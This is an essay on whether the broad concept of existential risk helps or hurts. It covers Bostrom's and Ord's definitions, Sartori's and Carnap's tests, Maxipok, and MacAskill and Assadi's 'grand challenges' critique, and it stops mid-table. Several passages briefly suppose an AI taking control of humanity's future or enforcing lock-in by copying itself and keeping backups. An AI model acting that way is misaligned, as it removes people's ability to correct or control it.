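# Is the breadth of the concept of existential risk an asset or a weakness?

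## What does "existential risk" cover, and in what ways is it broad?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another event that would permanently destroy most of humanity's long-term potential, meaning the value that people and their successors could still achieve. Commonly cited examples include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and badly designed AI. The term's present sense goes back to Bostrom's philosophy paper *Existential Risks* (2002), and a research field called existential risk studies has since developed around it. Climate scientists, risk analysts, AI researchers and lawyers now use the term too, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

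The term "existential risk" is deliberately broader than "extinction risk". It covers human extinction and also outcomes that people survive, such as a permanent collapse of civilization or a tyranny that never ends. Researchers disagree about whether including these outcomes does more good than harm, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing which of several definitions each of them is using.

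### How the definition changed

In 2002 Bostrom classified risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss, and a fatal car crash is a personal, terminal one. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal, whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its ...".

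The part of the definition after the "or" makes the concept broad, and the grid explains how it got there. Bostrom counted a life sentence in prison or a severe, permanent brain injury as "terminal", along with death, because either one wrecks a person's chance of living the life they hoped for. The definition applies the same thought to the species, so it covers outcomes in which humanity survives with its prospects ruined, as well as extinction.

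Bostrom also excluded some disasters. A world war with conventional weapons, a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade, and a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would all be horrible, but they don't count as existential risks because humanity could eventually recover.

*Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book edited by Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, introduced a second term, defined by the scale of harm. On the book's website, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom had founded, explained that an earthquake with 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage would not qualify, while an influenza pandemic with 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses would. Baum (2009), reviewing the book for *Risk Analysis*, took the larger pair of figures as its threshold. The new category was therefore based on countable harm rather than permanent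 loss of humanity's potential. Later authors have often set the threshold at the death of a tenth of humanity, now more than 800 million people, which is about eighty times the 2008 figure.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) then reworked the original scheme. It added rows to the grid for harms that reach many or nearly all future generations, and it defined existential risks as those that threaten either the "premature" extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or "the permanent and drastic destruction ...". Because the definition specifies "premature" extinction, the scheme counts it as a success if humanity dies out with the stars after achieving a good part of what it could. The word "desirable" adds a value judgment to the headline definition, which in 2002 had referred only to "potential".

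Bostrom's 2002 classes depended on whether humanity becomes "posthuman", which sounded like science fiction. He also replaced this with a drier milestone, technological maturity, the point at which economic productivity and control over nature come close to the highest feasible level. The four classes of existential risk differ in when things go wrong relative to that point.

| Class in 2013 | What happens | Nearest class in 2002 |
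|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Bangs |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never gets to maturity: it collapses for good, levels off, or goes through collapse and recovery again and again | Crunches |
| Flawed realization | Humanity gets to maturity but achieves only a small part of the possible value, beyond repair, either from the start or after a short good period | Shrieks, and some whimpers |
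| Subsequent ruination | Humanity gets to maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good | The remaining whimpers |

The two schemes classify some risks differently. In 2002 the whimpers included the slow erosion of human values through evolutionary competition and conquest by hostile aliens. In 2013 Bostrom classed the competition as flawed realization, a defect in how humanity reached maturity, and made alien conquest a leading example of subsequent ruination. He included that last class mostly for completeness, since people alive now can do little about it beyond helping humanity reach maturity in good shape.

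Bostrom's treatment of extinction also changed, though less noticeably. In 2002 he wrote that if it really were better not to exist, humanity's choosing to die out should not count as an existential disaster. His 2013 version counts every premature extinction, benign or not, and he says outright that badness is not part of the definition of an existential catastrophe. One can therefore classify an extinction without first deciding whether it would be bad. Classifying a future as a flawed realization does require a value judgment. One of Bostrom's examples is a rich and capable future run by machines with no conscious experience, and whether that is a failure depends on what one thinks makes a future worth having.

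The shortest definition comes from Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That potential consists of all the futures still open to humanity, and "destruction" includes cases in which a small part of it survives. Ord's definition drops technological maturity, and he replaces Bostrom's four-part scheme with three categories: extinction, a collapse of civilization with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out. A world that levels off and stays comfortable has its own subclass in Bostrom's scheme but no separate category in Ord's. Because Ord's definition is so short, it depends almost entirely on the meaning of "potential", which the philosopher Hilary Greaves, among others, has since tried to define formally.

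### Three waves of research

In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field up to 2020, Beard and Torres (2024) tie each change in the definition of existential risk to a change in who was doing the research and what they valued. They divide this history into a prehistory and three waves.

Before existential risk became a defined concept, ideas about such threats came from fiction writers, including Mary Shelley in *The Last Man* (1826), and from scientists alarmed by their own or their colleagues' work, especially on nuclear weapons. They mostly considered one threat at a time, and they feared extinction or the collapse of civilization.

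Bostrom's 2002 paper opens the first wave. Beard and Torres trace its definition to two commitments. One is total utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that adds most to the sum of well-being, so that a future with more happy people is better. The other is transhumanism, the view that humanity should use technology to overcome its biological limits. Together they explain why the definition is so wide. If most of the possible value lies with vast numbers of enhanced descendants, then humanity would lose almost all of that value even if it survived unchanged for a million years. Researchers in this wave used conventional methods. They sorted risks by their main cause, traced the steps from cause to disaster, and looked for a step to block.

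The second wave came with effective altruism, a movement that took shape after 2009 and tries to find out how to do the most good with limited resources, and with longtermism, the view that shaping the far future is a leading moral priority. People no longer had to accept transhumanism to take part. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed that an existential risk is an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value", where expected value is the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Beard and Torres describe the case that prompted the change, in which a world dictatorship oppresses people for a time and then falls. Under Bostrom's definition this was not an existential catastrophe, because nothing permanent happened, but under the new one it may have been, if the odds of a good future fell far enough on the day the dictatorship took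 power.

Some effective altruists also began to consider futures with suffering on an astronomical scale, which would be worse than extinction. Beard and Torres suggest that such a future would be acceptable under Bostrom's definition as long as it was technologically mature. That reading seems too hasty for the 2013 version of the definition, under which a mature civilization with far more misery than happiness looks like a clear case of flawed realization.

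The third wave brought in people from environmental science, disaster studies and public policy. They objected to sorting risks by single causes, since a modest shock can bring down an already fragile society. Many of them also had no interest in maximizing future value. Beard and Torres find this wave "less precise in its use of definitions" than the one before. Many of its members refer only to a specific scenario, such as human extinction or civilizational collapse. Others use the term global catastrophic risk instead. The philosopher Adrian Currie starts from a threat to the existence of something, which may be a species or crucial parts of a civilization.

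Beard and Torres place themselves in the third wave, and this colors their treatment of the first, whose goals they expect most people to find absurd. Their remark about imprecision counts against their own side, which is a reason to trust it. They also deny that any wave replaced another, and the dates support them, since Ord's definition, which is based entirely on potential, was published when the third wave was well under way.

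### Breadth, and what people mistake for it

A concept can be broad in the outcomes it covers, the causes it includes, or the disciplines it draws on, and it can be broad in one of these ways but narrow in another. Extinction risk covers a single outcome, yet Bostrom's list of ways to go extinct runs from asteroids and engineered viruses to the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone switches off. Confining the term to extinction would not remove any of these causes or any of the disciplines needed to study them. The third wave widened the range of causes and disciplines, while many of its members became less interested in the stranger outcomes. Beard and Torres describe a 2018 Cambridge framework whose six authors included an ecologist, a computational geneticist, a cosmologist and a specialist in disaster law.

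There is also a practical reason for the concept to cover many causes, whatever one's view of the far future. The Future of Humanity Institute pointed out that a large asteroid impact, a super-eruption and a nuclear war would all throw soot and aerosols into the atmosphere and disturb the climate. Research on how to grow food under a darkened sky therefore applies to all three.

A concept can be broad without being vague. A term is vague if it lacks a sharp border, however much it covers. "Adult", in a country that sets the age at eighteen, can cover tens of millions of people and still be exact. "Middle-aged Icelandic beekeeper" covers very few people but is vague, because middle age has no exact starting age. The word "drastically" in Bostrom's definition makes "existential risk" vague too. He did not say how much of the potential must be lost, and losing half of it is different from losing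 99 percent.

Ambiguity is a separate issue. Just as "football" names several games, each with exact rules, "existential risk" has several definitions. *Existential risk*, a reference page for AI alignment researchers by Bloom, Pace and colleagues, defines the term by "astronomically large negative consequences for humanity", and gives extinction and permanent global totalitarianism as examples. Its criterion is therefore the size of the harm, whereas Bostrom's is the effect on humanity's potential. A 2022 US statute uses the term only for human extinction. Two people using different definitions could agree on every fact about a threatened collapse of civilization and still appear to disagree about whether it is an existential risk.

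The concept also depends partly on values, as Bostrom accepts. Extinction and stagnation have purely descriptive criteria, but identifying flawed realization or subsequent ruination requires a value judgment. Bostrom compares the term to "democracy". Anyone can see that a jar of pebbles is not a democracy, but classifying some real governments requires taking a position on a question of value.

Bostrom's 2002 paper considers the possibility that a posthuman future is desirable partly because people alive today get to share in it. In that case, even a perfectly smooth transition eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, because nearly everyone now living would miss it, barring advances in life extension or the widespread freezing of the dead. Otherwise, the same future would be a great success. Bostrom left open whether the participation of people alive today matters in this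 way, and a more precise threshold for "drastically" would not help to answer that question.

### Two tests for a broad concept

Political scientists ran into a version of this problem half a century ago. The number of states was growing from about 80 in 1946 towards 150, and scholars were applying the same Western vocabulary to all of them. Sartori (1970) complained in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics* that they were covering more countries only by saying less, and saying it less precisely.

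A term must lose content to cover more cases, but in Sartori's view it need not lose precision. One way to widen a term is to drop some of its defining attributes openly and keep the rest as they were. "Civil service" applies only where there is a modern state, "administration" drops that condition and covers more cases, and "staff" covers more still. Each step up this "ladder of abstraction" gives less information about any one case, but the attributes that remain can stay exact. Mair (2008) similarly says that scholars have to lighten a concept if they want it to travel. The other way is to keep the word and its associations but blur them until the new cases fit. Sartori calls this conceptual stretching, and the result a "mere generality".

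Sartori also argued that even a very general concept has to exclude something. Political scientists of the 1950s had built a theory of politics on the "group" without explaining what is not a group. Sartori thought this meant no observation could show where the concept applied.

By this standard, the step from extinction to existential catastrophe seems legitimate. It drops the requirement that nobody is left, but keeps the requirements that the loss is permanent and that it destroys most of humanity's potential. The broader concept also clearly excludes some cases, such as the ten-year Reich. But it supports fewer inferences. Extinction means that there are no survivors, no institutions and no one to help, whereas an existential catastrophe does not even imply that anybody has died. Stretching would begin if a speaker quietly dropped permanence and called any enormous worldwide harm existential,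 while still relying on the word to suggest that recovery is impossible.

Ooki, in *G.Satori's Concept Ladder and its Criticisms*, reports that David Collier and Gary Goertz, among others, doubt that all concepts fit the ladder. An either-or definition like Bostrom's might fit poorly, because a risk has to meet only one of its two conditions. But extinction also ends humanity's potential, so one can read the whole definition as a single condition.

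Sartori's test shows what a term loses by being broad. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap is a better guide to what it might gain. In 1950 he described a method of replacing a rough concept with a more exact one, which he called explication. He wanted the replacement to be exact, fruitful, simple, and similar to the original concept, but it could still differ considerably from the original. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* recounts, Carnap was content that zoologists had stopped counting whales as fish, because the narrower concept was more useful in biology. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* adds a more recent example, the definition of "planet" that astronomers adopted in 2006, which kept eight of the familiar nine planets and excluded Pluto. Simplicity ranks last among the criteria and is used to choose between candidates that otherwise do equally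 well.

All four are matters of degree. An explication can be better or worse for a given purpose, but none is the correct one, and several can exist side by side. On this view, a lawyer who means extinction by "existential risk" and a philosopher who means lost potential need not disagree, as long as each says which concept they are using.

The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that to replace an everyday concept with a technical one "is not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". Carnap replied that many such problems exist only because the everyday wording is confused. Strawson's objection still has some force here, because someone who asks whether humanity will survive, and is told about a comfortable world where people stop inventing things, may fairly feel that the subject has changed.

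Of Carnap's four criteria, fruitfulness is the hardest to judge. Carnap mainly meant that a fruitful concept appears in many general statements, as "temperature" does in the laws of physics and "warm" does not. The best-known general statement about existential catastrophes is Bostrom's maxipok rule, which says to maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule gives the concept a use, but it is advice rather than a law. To be fruitful in Carnap's sense, the concept would have to support statements that are true of extinction, permanent collapse and permanent tyranny alike, and that do not follow trivially from the definition. Exactness would not make up for a lack of such statements, since "object weighing more than a kilogram" is extremely broad and perfectly exact, yet no science has a use for it.

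## Why put extinction, collapse and permanent tyranny in one category?

The case for the broad category begins with a comparison that the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit made at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He considered three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is clearly worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He thought most people would choose the difference between peace and the war with survivors, but he believed that the difference between the two wars is "very much greater".

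Parfit was comparing futures. Counting only deaths would lead to the opposite conclusion, because in a world of eight billion people the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills 80 million more. But the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If that possible history were a single day, even ten thousand years would take only about 0.9 seconds. People who survive the first war can still have the rest of that history.

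Parfit expected two groups with very different values to object to extinction. Classical utilitarians would object because it would prevent most of the happiness there could have been. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about science, art and progress towards a just world. They would object because the highest achievements in these areas would come in future centuries.

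### From extinction to other lost futures

Parfit wrote only about extinction, but his argument assumes, without saying so, that the 1 percent who survive the war will recover. Maheshwari's *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?* describes *The Precipice*'s retelling of the case, in which the survivors may go through centuries of dark age, still almost nothing against a billion years. If they never rebuild, the death toll is the same but nearly all of civilization's possible future is lost, so by Parfit's reasoning the war belongs in the same category as extinction. A permanent global tyranny could belong there too, even if nobody died in setting it up.

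In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) says his three kinds of catastrophe share this permanence, because each leaves humanity stuck for good in a bad set of futures. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he described the two kinds that humanity would survive. In one, a disaster ruins the environment along with civilization, and people remain foragers forever. In the other, which he called "a world in chains", a totalitarian regime gains global power and never loses it. He granted that this might still sound technologically impossible.

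The case for including collapse is weaker than the case for including extinction. If humanity lived on for a million years as contented foragers, there would be a great deal of happiness but no modern science, so Parfit's two groups could disagree about how much had been lost. *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics* points out that, on some views in population ethics, such a collapse may not matter at all, while a future full of miserable lives matters very much.

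Ord also gave a reason for the grouping that does not depend on the size of the loss. People usually learn to manage a danger by failing, studying what went wrong and writing better rules, but after an existential catastrophe nobody can apply the lesson. This follows from permanence and adds little to the definition, but it has practical consequences. Researchers have to estimate the risk without a record of past cases, and politicians have to act when no disaster in living memory has frightened voters. These problems are the same for an engineered plague and an unbreakable dictatorship. They also arise for some disasters that humanity would survive, such as a full-scale nuclear war, so they are not unique to existential risks.

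A stronger practical argument comes from a danger Ord mentioned in the same interview. Institutions that must never fail may overreach, and so diminish humanity's potential in a different way. A government that counted only extinction would have a reason to accept a permanent police state if it slightly lowered the chance that everyone dies. If both outcomes belong to one category, the government has to weigh them against each other.

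The breadth also lets people who disagree about extinction agree that some existential risks matter. Some philosophers hold that bringing a person into existence cannot benefit that person, so they may see little loss if there are no future generations. The philosopher Nick Beckstead addressed them with one of Parfit's examples, in which a community uses up its resources, lives slightly better for two centuries, and leaves everyone afterwards much worse off. Nearly everyone thinks conserving the resources would have been better. If improving the lives of a hundred times as many people matters about a hundred times as much, then keeping a vast future population out of misery matters enormously, even to someone indifferent to whether that population exists.

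### Maxipok and Bostrom's condition

Bostrom's Maxipok rule, which puts avoiding existential catastrophe first, is also based on the size of the loss. He offered it as a rule of thumb for acting out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole, so it doesn't address personal obligations, such as those to friends.

Applying the rule means sorting all possible futures into two groups and looking only at the odds of ending up in the good one. This saves a lot of work, because nobody has to compare one flourishing civilization with another. It also ignores differences within each group. A mediocre future counts the same as a splendid one as long as neither is a catastrophe, and a painless extinction counts the same as an eternity of torture.

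How much this matters depends on how much the possible futures differ in value. Suppose humanity faces a 10 percent risk of a catastrophe that would leave a future worth 0. If every other future is worth between 98 and 100, improving those futures can add at most 1.8 points of expected value, while removing the risk adds about 10. Maxipok works well in that case. But if the other futures range evenly from 0 to 100, with an average of 50, removing the risk adds 5 points, and raising the average to 60 adds 9.

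In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) accepted Bostrom's premises that the future could be astronomically large and valuable, and that the most important thing about our actions is how they affect it. But he denied that reducing existential risk must therefore be the best way to influence the future. We can also aim for what he called trajectory changes, which are lasting shifts in how the world develops. Preventing an existential catastrophe is an extreme example, but there are many smaller ones. The writing of the US Constitution was one, because the document could easily have been different and is now hard to change. By contrast, Edison's work on the light bulb only made it arrive sooner, since someone else would have invented it.

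Preventing extinction would clearly do more good than improving social norms so that the future goes a millionth better. Beckstead replied that the bigger problem is not always the better one to work on, because it also matters how much people can do about each problem and how many are already trying. He suspected that the best trajectory changes would come from broad efforts such as better education, science and politics, since nobody could have predicted the effects of Jesus's life, for example. He did not claim to have shown that such efforts are better than working directly on existential risks.

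Beckstead emailed Bostrom the argument in advance and published his reply at the end of the post on 27 May 2013. Bostrom wrote that his concept is most useful if the futures that could plausibly happen "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", one very good and the other very bad. If plausible futures vary continuously, he wrote, the concept is less useful and one needs a more complicated calculation. He gave two reasons to expect a sharp division. Extinction is close to all-or-nothing, and many sufficiently good civilizations might approach the best possible course over time. He also allowed that some things, such as global values and coordination, might vary continuously and affect the long-term outcome accordingly.

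In the reply, Bostrom defended stopping at existential risk. He observed that one can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until it amounts to only "do what is best" and the analytic philosopher has achieved "perfect sterility". A useful category has to leave some things out, and Bostrom expected that what his leaves out would seldom matter much.

### A certain loss and a risk of total loss

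Nearly thirteen years later, the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Guive Assadi argued that this is a bad bet. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, split the value of an action into two parts, using these symbols:

- x is the action, and b is a baseline in which one simply wastes the time or money.
- V is the value of the future, on a scale where an existential catastrophe is worth 0.
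- Px and Pb are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe after x and after b.
- Kx and Kb are the expected values of V after x and after b, given that no existential catastrophe happens.

The gain in expected value from doing x instead of b is then

(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

The first term, called existential impact, is the change in the odds of a good future, multiplied by what that future was worth to begin with. The second term, called trajectory impact, is the change in what a surviving future is worth, multiplied by the probability of having one. Maxipok is safe to follow when trajectory impact is always small.

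In their main example it is not. Small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone on Earth, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. If they do, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1 percent to 0. But the new government also reduces cultural and moral diversity and permanently increases authoritarian control, which makes the future 5 percent less valuable at all times.

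Suppose a good future is worth 100 without a world government (Kb) and 95 with one (Kx), and the government raises the probability of a good future from 0.99 (Pb) to 1 (Px). The existential impact is 0.01 × 100, or +1, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100), or −5. The total is −4, so the world government makes things worse, yet anyone who follows Maxipok has to support it. With a 5 percent loss of value, the government would be worth having only if the original risk of extinction were above 5 percent.

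The example works because a 5 percent loss is too small to count as existential. Suppose instead that a different world government would leave the future as good as before, but with a 5 percent chance of turning into a permanent tyranny worth nothing. This one change shows both the strength and the weakness of the broad concept.

| Choice | Risk of extinction | Risk of worthless permanent tyranny | Value of the future otherwise | Expected value |
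|---|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 1% | 0% | 100 | 99 |
| World government with a certain 5% loss | 0% | 0% | 95 | 95 |
| World government with a 5% risk of tyranny | 0% | 5% | 100 | 95 |

Someone who counts only extinction would mistakenly accept either government. Someone who follows Maxipok avoids one of these mistakes, because the tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe, but still accepts the certain loss, which is just as bad in expectation. Widening the concept from extinction to existential catastrophe therefore corrects one mistake but leaves a similar one.

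### Are futures either very good or nearly worthless?

Maxipok would still be a good guide if cases like this were rare. MacAskill and Assadi call the assumption that would make them rare "Dichotomy". It holds that, whatever anyone does, the difference humanity makes to the value of the universe will almost certainly be either close to zero or very high. Maxipok follows if people can also shift the odds between these two kinds of outcome, and if differences within each kind are tiny by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi grant both extra assumptions. They give three arguments for Dichotomy, then argue against it.

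One argument develops Bostrom's remark about civilizations that approach the best course. A society good enough to achieve 1 percent of the possible value might be drawn on towards 90 percent, much as a planet's gravity captures some passing objects while others escape. There is an economic reason to expect this. Extra wealth soon stops adding much to a person's own comfort, but a person who wants to do good can always do more. Very rich future people with even a weak desire to do good might therefore spend nearly everything on it.

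MacAskill and Assadi answer with the example of an immortal dictator, who could learn what is good and not care, or could avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Some selfish desires are also hard to satisfy, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to collect star systems. And people who spend their fortunes on moral goals may have mistaken moral views and, for example, fill the galaxy with temples to their god. One reader replied that people who want to do whatever is right, rather than advance a particular cause, might come to agree by pooling what they know. Agreement would make their futures more alike, but those futures would not be good if the shared conclusion were mistaken.

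Another argument for Dichotomy assumes that the value of an outcome has an upper limit. In the version that MacAskill and Assadi discuss, this value is f(v1 + v2 + … + vn), where each v is one individual's well-being and f always rises but never passes a fixed limit. If the limit is low, almost any thriving civilization gets close to it. This has some intuitive support. Suppose a hundred billion happy and free people live at peace on a restored Earth. MacAskill and Assadi cannot think of any future so good that it would be worth giving up this world for a 0.1 percent chance of that future and a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction.

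But the limit has to fall within a narrow range, low enough for most surviving civilizations to come near it and high enough that the universe is not near it already. The view also makes today's decisions depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens fared, because their well-being counts toward the sum. If the sum is already huge, humanity can move it only a short way along the curve, and over that distance the curve is almost a straight line. Someone who believes in the limit would then act much like someone who thinks value has no limit.

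A more serious problem is that badness does not seem to have a limit. Parfit argued for this in 1984 by comparing two hells. In one, ten innocent people suffer agony for fifty years. In the other, ten million people suffer just as badly for fifty years minus a day. If extra suffering stopped mattering beyond some total, the second hell might be no worse than the first, which he found very implausible. MacAskill and Assadi infer that bad futures would form a long tail, from slightly bad to unimaginably bad, rather than the cluster near zero that Dichotomy requires. With about 10^22 star systems in reach, even a minuscule chance of the worst case would make human survival bad in expectation, a conclusion that defenders of Maxipok would not want.

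A commenter doubted that vast numbers of people would ever live lives worse than death, unless someone deliberately created suffering as a threat, because people could end their own lives. I think this underestimates the problem if we take permanent tyranny seriously, because its victims are the people least likely to have that freedom.

The remaining argument is that the best way of using energy and matter may produce vastly more value than almost any other likely use. This argument needs neither convergence nor a ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi call the product of that best use "valorium". The future of a civilization that makes valorium would be so good that any other civilization's future would be worth almost nothing by comparison. They make this precise by requiring the near-best uses to be, on average, more than a thousand times as efficient as the other uses that produce positive value.

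MacAskill and Assadi collect evidence about human experience, but it is thin. In one preliminary survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. That suggests a wide spread, though a factor of two is far less than a factor of a thousand. Research on perception suggests a narrower spread, since the felt strength of a light or sound grows only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus. Both could be true. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while holding one baby is many times better than eating ice cream. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about valorium.

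Their best objection applies even if valorium exists. Different groups may end up controlling different parts of space, and the distances between stars may make each territory easy to defend. If the groups that make valorium hold 30 percent of the resources, the future gets roughly 30 percent of the possible value, and their share could as easily be 10 or 60 percent. One commenter thought this division might support Dichotomy, because with a vast number of groups the good and bad ones would average out, and most surviving futures would have similar totals. But this requires the groups to develop independently. If they inherit their values from the few societies that first settle space, a change in those societies beforehand would shift the average.

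MacAskill and Assadi also appeal to uncertainty. Someone who gives some weight to both Dichotomy and a smooth spread of futures ends up expecting a distribution with substantial probability in the middle. They concede that this argument is too simple, because the highest-stakes possibilities might dominate the average. However, anyone who lets them dominate must also take seriously a theory on which the best uses are a hundred thousand times better, and then one on which they are ten billion times better, with no obvious place to stop.

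### Does anything except extinction last?

Another defense of focusing on catastrophe is that the effects of everything else eventually fade. Dictatorships fall and values drift, so perhaps only extinction makes a difference in a million years. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this claim would support a narrower rule than Maxipok, namely to maximize the chance that civilization of human origin survives. An AI that replaced humanity would count as a continuation of that civilization, so preventing such a takeover would no longer be a priority.

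They reject the claim because they think lock-in, a state civilization is extremely unlikely ever to leave, is at least as likely this century as extinction. Artificial general intelligence, AI with human-level abilities across the board, could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself, storing backups and checking that its goals had not changed. The first division of space among rival groups might also last. Short-lived regimes could then have permanent effects. For example, a dictator who holds power for ten years might use them to gain another twenty, and reach advanced AI within that time. One commenter was less sure, because an AI with fixed values would keep learning about the world, and new evidence could change how it understood those values.

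How broad the concept ought to be depends largely on which outcomes can be permanent. If only extinction can, permanent tyranny is impossible and the term "extinction risk" is enough. If humanity can get stuck in states of every quality, from slightly disappointing to hellish, even "existential risk" leaves out too much. Bostrom's category fits if civilizations can get stuck permanently, but nearly always in a very good or very bad state.

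### Grand challenges and the replies

MacAskill and Assadi propose that people concerned with the long term work on "grand challenges" instead of existential risk. An event qualifies if the decisions people make around it could raise or lower the expected value of the whole future by 0.1 percent or more. That is about 0.1 points on the scale used above, and the choice about a world government is worth forty times as much. Their examples include the rights of digital beings, the rules for settling space, and the institutions in place when advanced AI arrives. Some of the measures they propose are modest, such as treaties that lapse unless governments renew them, or a temporary ban on claiming resources in space.

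The new category of grand challenges includes many more kinds of outcome than existential risk does, but it probably excludes the standard example of an existential risk, an asteroid that could end humanity. By Ord's estimate, which Maheshwari reports, all natural risks together have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction in the next hundred years. Eliminating them would raise the value of the future by roughly 0.01 percent, a tenth of the threshold.

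The proposal drew several replies when *Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) summarized it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. One commenter objected that a rule of thumb cannot be false. It can only lead to good choices more or less often than the alternatives, and one invented case does not show how often. On this reading, MacAskill and Assadi had refuted a much stronger principle than the one Bostrom proposed. They had shown that some actions could be better than those Maxipok favours, but had not shown that people looking for grand challenges would find such actions.

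I think the objection succeeds against part of *Against Maxipok*. Bostrom did call Maxipok a rule of thumb, but he had also written in 2003 that for utilitarians of a certain kind existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", and many of his readers took him at his word. The point about guidance is harder to answer. Identifying a grand challenge requires estimating changes of a tenth of a percent in the value of the entire future, and nobody knows how to do that. Existential risks are already hard to assess. A reader of the paper's newsletter edition complained that people cannot even tell whether slowing AI development or pressing ahead would reduce the danger.

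The same forum commenter offered a weaker version of Dichotomy, which seems to me the best defence of Bostrom's category. On this version, most foreseeable lasting changes that lead away from the best futures may leave less than a tenth of the value otherwise possible, which would make them existential catastrophes too. A universe split evenly between a good civilization and a useless one would be an exception, but the weaker version allows exceptions. The claim about "most" changes is still a guess, and the invented world government, with its loss of exactly 5 percent, is not evidence for or against it.

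Another commenter defended Maxipok by arguing that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or decision procedures should become permanent. This is a good reason to be wary of basing treaties on grand challenges. It is also a reason to be wary of the wider parts of Bostrom's category, since the three governments would disagree about which regimes are tyrannies even if they all wanted to avoid extinction.

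## Can the broad definition be made exact?

When rival governments disagree about which regimes are tyrannies, a precise definition might show whether they disagree about the facts, about what makes a future good, or only about a word, though no definition will make them agree. Bostrom's and Ord's definitions are little help here, because both rest on "potential" and neither author says exactly what it is. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) considers the possible replacements and finds a counterexample or a drawback for nearly every one. She presents them as a list of options and warns that her arguments for preferring one to another are often far from conclusive.

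### Extinction as a measuring stick

Greaves starts with the simplest candidate definition, the extinction of the human species. One problem is that humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, which Bostrom had addressed by adding the word "premature". Another is that *Homo sapiens* might evolve into something else or be replaced by other beings that think and feel as we do. She therefore revises the definition to the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Under this wording, people who had settled other planets would count as survivors if Earth became uninhabitable, but unrelated aliens would not.

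This is still too narrow for her purposes, since it leaves out permanent collapse, permanent tyranny, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support without bringing the end of humanity any closer. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an odder example, in which a superintelligent AI takes control and makes the future almost worthless, but keeps some humans alive, much as we keep giant pandas.

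To include such cases, Greaves uses extinction as the standard of comparison, so that an existential catastrophe is any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. This works only if premature extinction would be enormously bad, and she gives several reasons someone might doubt that. For example, they might care far more about preventing suffering than about adding happiness, or believe that other animals would be better off without us. They could still want a word for permanent tyranny, but they would have to compare it to something other than extinction, and Greaves leaves open what that would be.

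### Actual losses and expected losses

The next candidate is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves defines that value as the amount that would be lost if everyone died at once and painlessly. Nobody could be certain, when an event happened, that it met this definition. A world dictatorship might look permanent but fall after a decade, and so turn out not to have been an existential catastrophe. Greaves accepts this uncertainty because people could still try to prevent takeovers that would probably be permanent.

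Greaves worries that the broad definition includes events that nobody would think of preventing. Suppose you help someone across the road. The small delay changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later one consequence is a permanent tyranny. By this definition, your help was an existential catastrophe. One could exclude such cases by counting only harm within the event itself, as the deaths in the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami are part of what we mean by the tsunami. But this would also exclude extinction, because almost all of the loss comes in the ages afterwards. One could instead require the harm to be reasonably predictable, but Greaves thinks that anyone who goes this far may as well talk about expected value.

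Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had arrived at expected value by a different argument. They imagined a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves only a slight chance that humanity will ever escape. Bostrom's definition doesn't settle whether the takeover is an existential catastrophe. If it is not, the term excludes the kind of event people use it to warn about. If it is, and humanity later escapes, the loss was not "permanent". They concluded that "potential isn't binary", and so measured the loss in expected value.

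Greaves turns this proposal into an inequality. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X)).

- E is the expected value of the future as things stand.
- E(C) is the expected value of the future if C happens.
- E(X) is the expected value of the future if humanity goes extinct immediately but painlessly.
- α is a fraction below 1 that sets how large the loss has to be.

The bracket on the right is the expected value of humanity's survival. C is an existential catastrophe if it destroys more than a fraction α of that value. Suppose extinction is worth 0, the present outlook is worth 100, and life under a permanent dictatorship or after a permanent collapse is worth roughly 0.

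| Event | Outlook afterwards | Loss | Catastrophe at α = 50%? | Catastrophe at α = 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| Dictatorship with a 1% chance of full escape | 1 | 99 | Yes | Yes |
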